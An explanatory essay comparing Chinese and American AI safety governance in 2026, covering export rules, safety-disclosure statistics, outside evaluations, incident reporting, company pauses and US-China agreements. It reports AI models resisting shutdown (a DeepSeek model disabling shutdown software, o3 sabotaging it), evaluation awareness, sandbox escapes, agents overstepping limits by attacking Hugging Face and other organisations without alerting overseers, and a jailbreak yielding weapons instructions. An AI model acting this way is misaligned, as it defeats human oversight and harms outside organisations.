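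The draft is an odd safety precaution because a model that could copy itself would be illegal to export but still legal to use in China, where it could do just as much damage. The ban might also discourage testing. A company that suspects its new model can escape a sandbox would be barred from transferring the model itself abroad if a test confirmed this, though it could still sell foreigners online access. Without a test, it may be able to say honestly that it has no such evidence. The ministries could prevent this by running the tests themselves, but the draft does little more than give them a reason to.

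Companies had to start registering exports immediately, before the rules were final. Within six days, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and finished the procedures for releasing models openly, The Business Times reports, citing an account linked to Chinese state television. The account also said companies could keep selling as usual. Six days is a short time to check models for dangerous capabilities, though officials may already have known these models well.

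#### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and other American executives called for slower AI development. In Chinese state media, China Daily called the idea a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, complained of "fearmongering".

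The next day Guo said that AI was developing so fast that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop it getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A government can want safeguards and still refuse a pause proposed by companies that are ahead of its own, especially when Amodei's case for the pause rested on keeping democracies in the lead. The American government hadn't accepted the proposal either, which makes China's refusal weaker evidence of recklessness.

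### What Chinese developers publish

The prediction about secrecy has the clearest numbers behind it. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters story, gives the results:

| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
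| The result was available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases, for which the researchers presumably found some statement about safety but no result they could match to the model.

They counted a model only if they found a specific result on a topic such as harmful answers, privacy, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). They did not count a company's general claim that it had trained a model to be safe. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that 741 of the models were for products and 116 for research, and that a result for a company's main model did not count for its other sizes and versions.

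This last rule makes the percentage hard to interpret. A company that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes a thorough test of only the largest scores 10%, while a company that releases a single model with one short test scores 100%. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking companies by their scores. The count also includes models from 2021, when few developers anywhere published safety results.

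A more basic limit is that the count excludes private tests. Companies could have tested all 857 models without publishing the results, and the regulator may have seen some of those results during registration. The count therefore measures what outsiders can check, not how careful the companies are. Public results still matter because other developers can't learn from results they never see.

SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American developers, and there seems to be no comparable count by anyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish long safety reports with some of their major models, but the same method might well give a low percentage for American developers too if it included every small model since 2021. Another finding was that no major Chinese developer had released any of its most advanced models with public tests of dangerous capabilities in hacking, biology and loss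 of control. This is more telling than the percentage because it leaves out smaller models.

Other comparisons give similar results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that had published a policy on severe risks from advanced AI. Most are American and none is Chinese, though the list predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its own policy.

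A published policy can still be weak. xAI, Elon Musk's company, is on METR's list, but its threshold for loss of control allows any dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers (2025).

#### What outside testers found

For Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, staff at the China Media Project, a research group, got instructions for making explosives and anthrax from DeepSeek's R1 and an Alibaba model. It took them about five minutes, using a jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. When they tried one of the same prompts on OpenAI's models, OpenAI closed their accounts. The test was informal, with no counts of successes and failures, but it supports the suspicion that a country can regulate AI heavily and still neglect some of its most dangerous uses.

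Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran a more careful test in October 2026, putting a new DeepSeek model through 34 evaluations. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

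The model did better than earlier DeepSeek versions on several tests. But it often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

An American model had done no better on a similar test. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't told to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. The tests differed, so the figures don't show which model is safer, but they suggest that the problem comes from how developers train these systems, regardless of the government the developers live under.

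Fangcun's report is also evidence against complete secrecy, since a Chinese group published embarrassing results about one of the country's best-known companies. But DeepSeek gave Fangcun no special access, so Fangcun tested the model through the same public service as any customer. A test before release would have been much more useful, because in the week after release the model was the most used on OpenRouter, a site that gives developers access to many models, and processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text) there.

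Foreigners have found problems too. In August, researchers reported that Kimi K3 had got round a test sandbox from Britain's AI Security Institute. None of these cases began with a Chinese developer announcing its own accident. Chinese developers may have had no serious accidents, may not have noticed them, or may have kept quiet about them. Covid-19 is a reason to take the last possibility seriously, but it can't show which is true.

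### Washington leaves safety to companies and states

In October 2023 US President Joe Biden issued a binding order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the federal government about their training and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

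A voluntary agreement replaced the requirement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

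Three days before he signed it, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead over China at a year or more and gave it as a reason not to share technology. In November he told reporters that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

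In the race models, a longer lead allows a country to take more precautions but doesn't require it to. If Trump is right that the United States is ahead, the federal government has so far chosen to keep its lead rather than use it to take more precautions. China's leaders have talked more than Trump about losing control of AI, and China requires a review before public release. If only federal action is counted for the United States, this comparison is evidence against the claim that democratic governments are more careful.

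State governments have done more. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. These laws bind companies that matter worldwide, because most of the leading American developers are headquartered in California.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes Governor Gavin Newsom's proposals from that November. The state would set safety standards and require independent tests both during training and before release. It could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The legislature may weaken or reject these recommendations, but as written they would address dangerous capabilities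 much more directly than China's binding rules do.

California could propose these rules because the president doesn't choose its governor. A Chinese province doesn't have that freedom, though the central government could impose the same rules on the whole country.

### How the American incidents became public

AI agents built by American companies broke into several real organisations in 2026. In the worst known case, in July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, coordinated through a makeshift message board and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to do well in the test. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out that no agent alerted a researcher, and that OpenAI did not notice the attack until a target began to trace it.

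The incidents became public in different ways, according to the companies' own reports, Anadolu Agency, Reuters and the Associated Press:

| Incident in 2026 | Who made it public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations in misconfigured tests, from April | Anthropic, on 30 July |
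| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government health portal | The Australian government, in September |
| OpenAI agents probe American government websites, summer | OpenAI, in September |
| An agent in OpenAI training gets past a network filter and questions an outside chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI, within days |

Victims made two of these incidents public, and the companies could not have hidden them for long even if they had wanted to. The companies disclosed the others themselves, including one that harmed nobody outside the company. OpenAI also let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish what it found. These incidents became public much faster than the Green Run, which stayed secret for decades. This may be partly because the victims could investigate for themselves and talk to reporters.

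The table shows that other developers could learn from several serious accidents within weeks. Chinese regulators learned from them too, since Framework 3.0 describes a breakout very like the one in July. The table can't include unreported incidents, so it doesn't show that American companies disclose everything.

#### The pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, covering training, testing and any use in which they operate other software. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI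 also shelved a model planned for release in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These count as safety precautions because they delayed the companies and probably cost them a lot of money. They are also better evidence of caution than anything in Framework 3.0. But the companies took them voluntarily. No federal official ordered a pause, and no federal rule sets the conditions for ending one. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026, partly because its competitors might not pause.

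The pauses are therefore better evidence about these companies than about democratic government. Democracy may have helped indirectly, because a free press and independent victims make a cover-up harder, and customers can leave. The companies may also have paused because what they found frightened them. A Chinese company that found its agents attacking a foreign website might pause too, and the government might order it to. So far nobody outside China has been able to observe such a case.

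### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' published accounts of the meeting include this. Neither country is known to have planned to hand that decision to AI, so both gave up little by agreeing, and the agreement is a weak test of their caution. Soviet leaders had shown the same reluctance to hand over the decision when they rejected an automatic version of Perimeter.

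#### Military AI

The understanding on other military uses is broader and much vaguer. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that the two men had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. The first version would rule out a drone picking its own target in a small raid, but the second might not.

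VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That is consistent with what Bessent said but doesn't mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would apply the agreement or check that the other was keeping it.

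Both armed forces also have reasons to automate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster and act before an enemy does. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Under wartime pressure, a person might approve whatever the machine recommends, and both governments could still claim that a human was involved.

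#### The incident channel

In September 2026 Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House summary, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both plans. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials still had to settle the details when the leaders met in Shenzhen eight weeks later.

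If a Chinese model escaped and Beijing used a working channel to tell Washington within hours, that would be strong evidence against the argument about secrecy. But having a hotline doesn't guarantee that a government will answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The United States might also keep quiet, particularly if the escaped system came from a secret military project. Trump's reluctance to "open it up" to a country that is behind suggests he would want to say as little as possible.

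### Russia and the Gulf states

Russia would be a useful case because, by most accounts, it is a personalist regime. But its companies are well behind the American and Chinese leaders, and there is little public evidence about how they test their models. Several large Russian companies, including Sber and Yandex, signed a voluntary code of AI ethics in 2021. No Russian developer appears on METR's list of safety policies.

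G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, has published a safety framework for advanced AI. The United Arab Emirates is an authoritarian monarchy and the president's brother chairs G42, so the framework is the clearest sign that authoritarian rule doesn't stop a developer from publishing a safety policy. It is weaker evidence that such rulers fear AI, because G42 has a good commercial reason to look careful. It depends on Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and on American chips, which it needs the US government's permission to buy.
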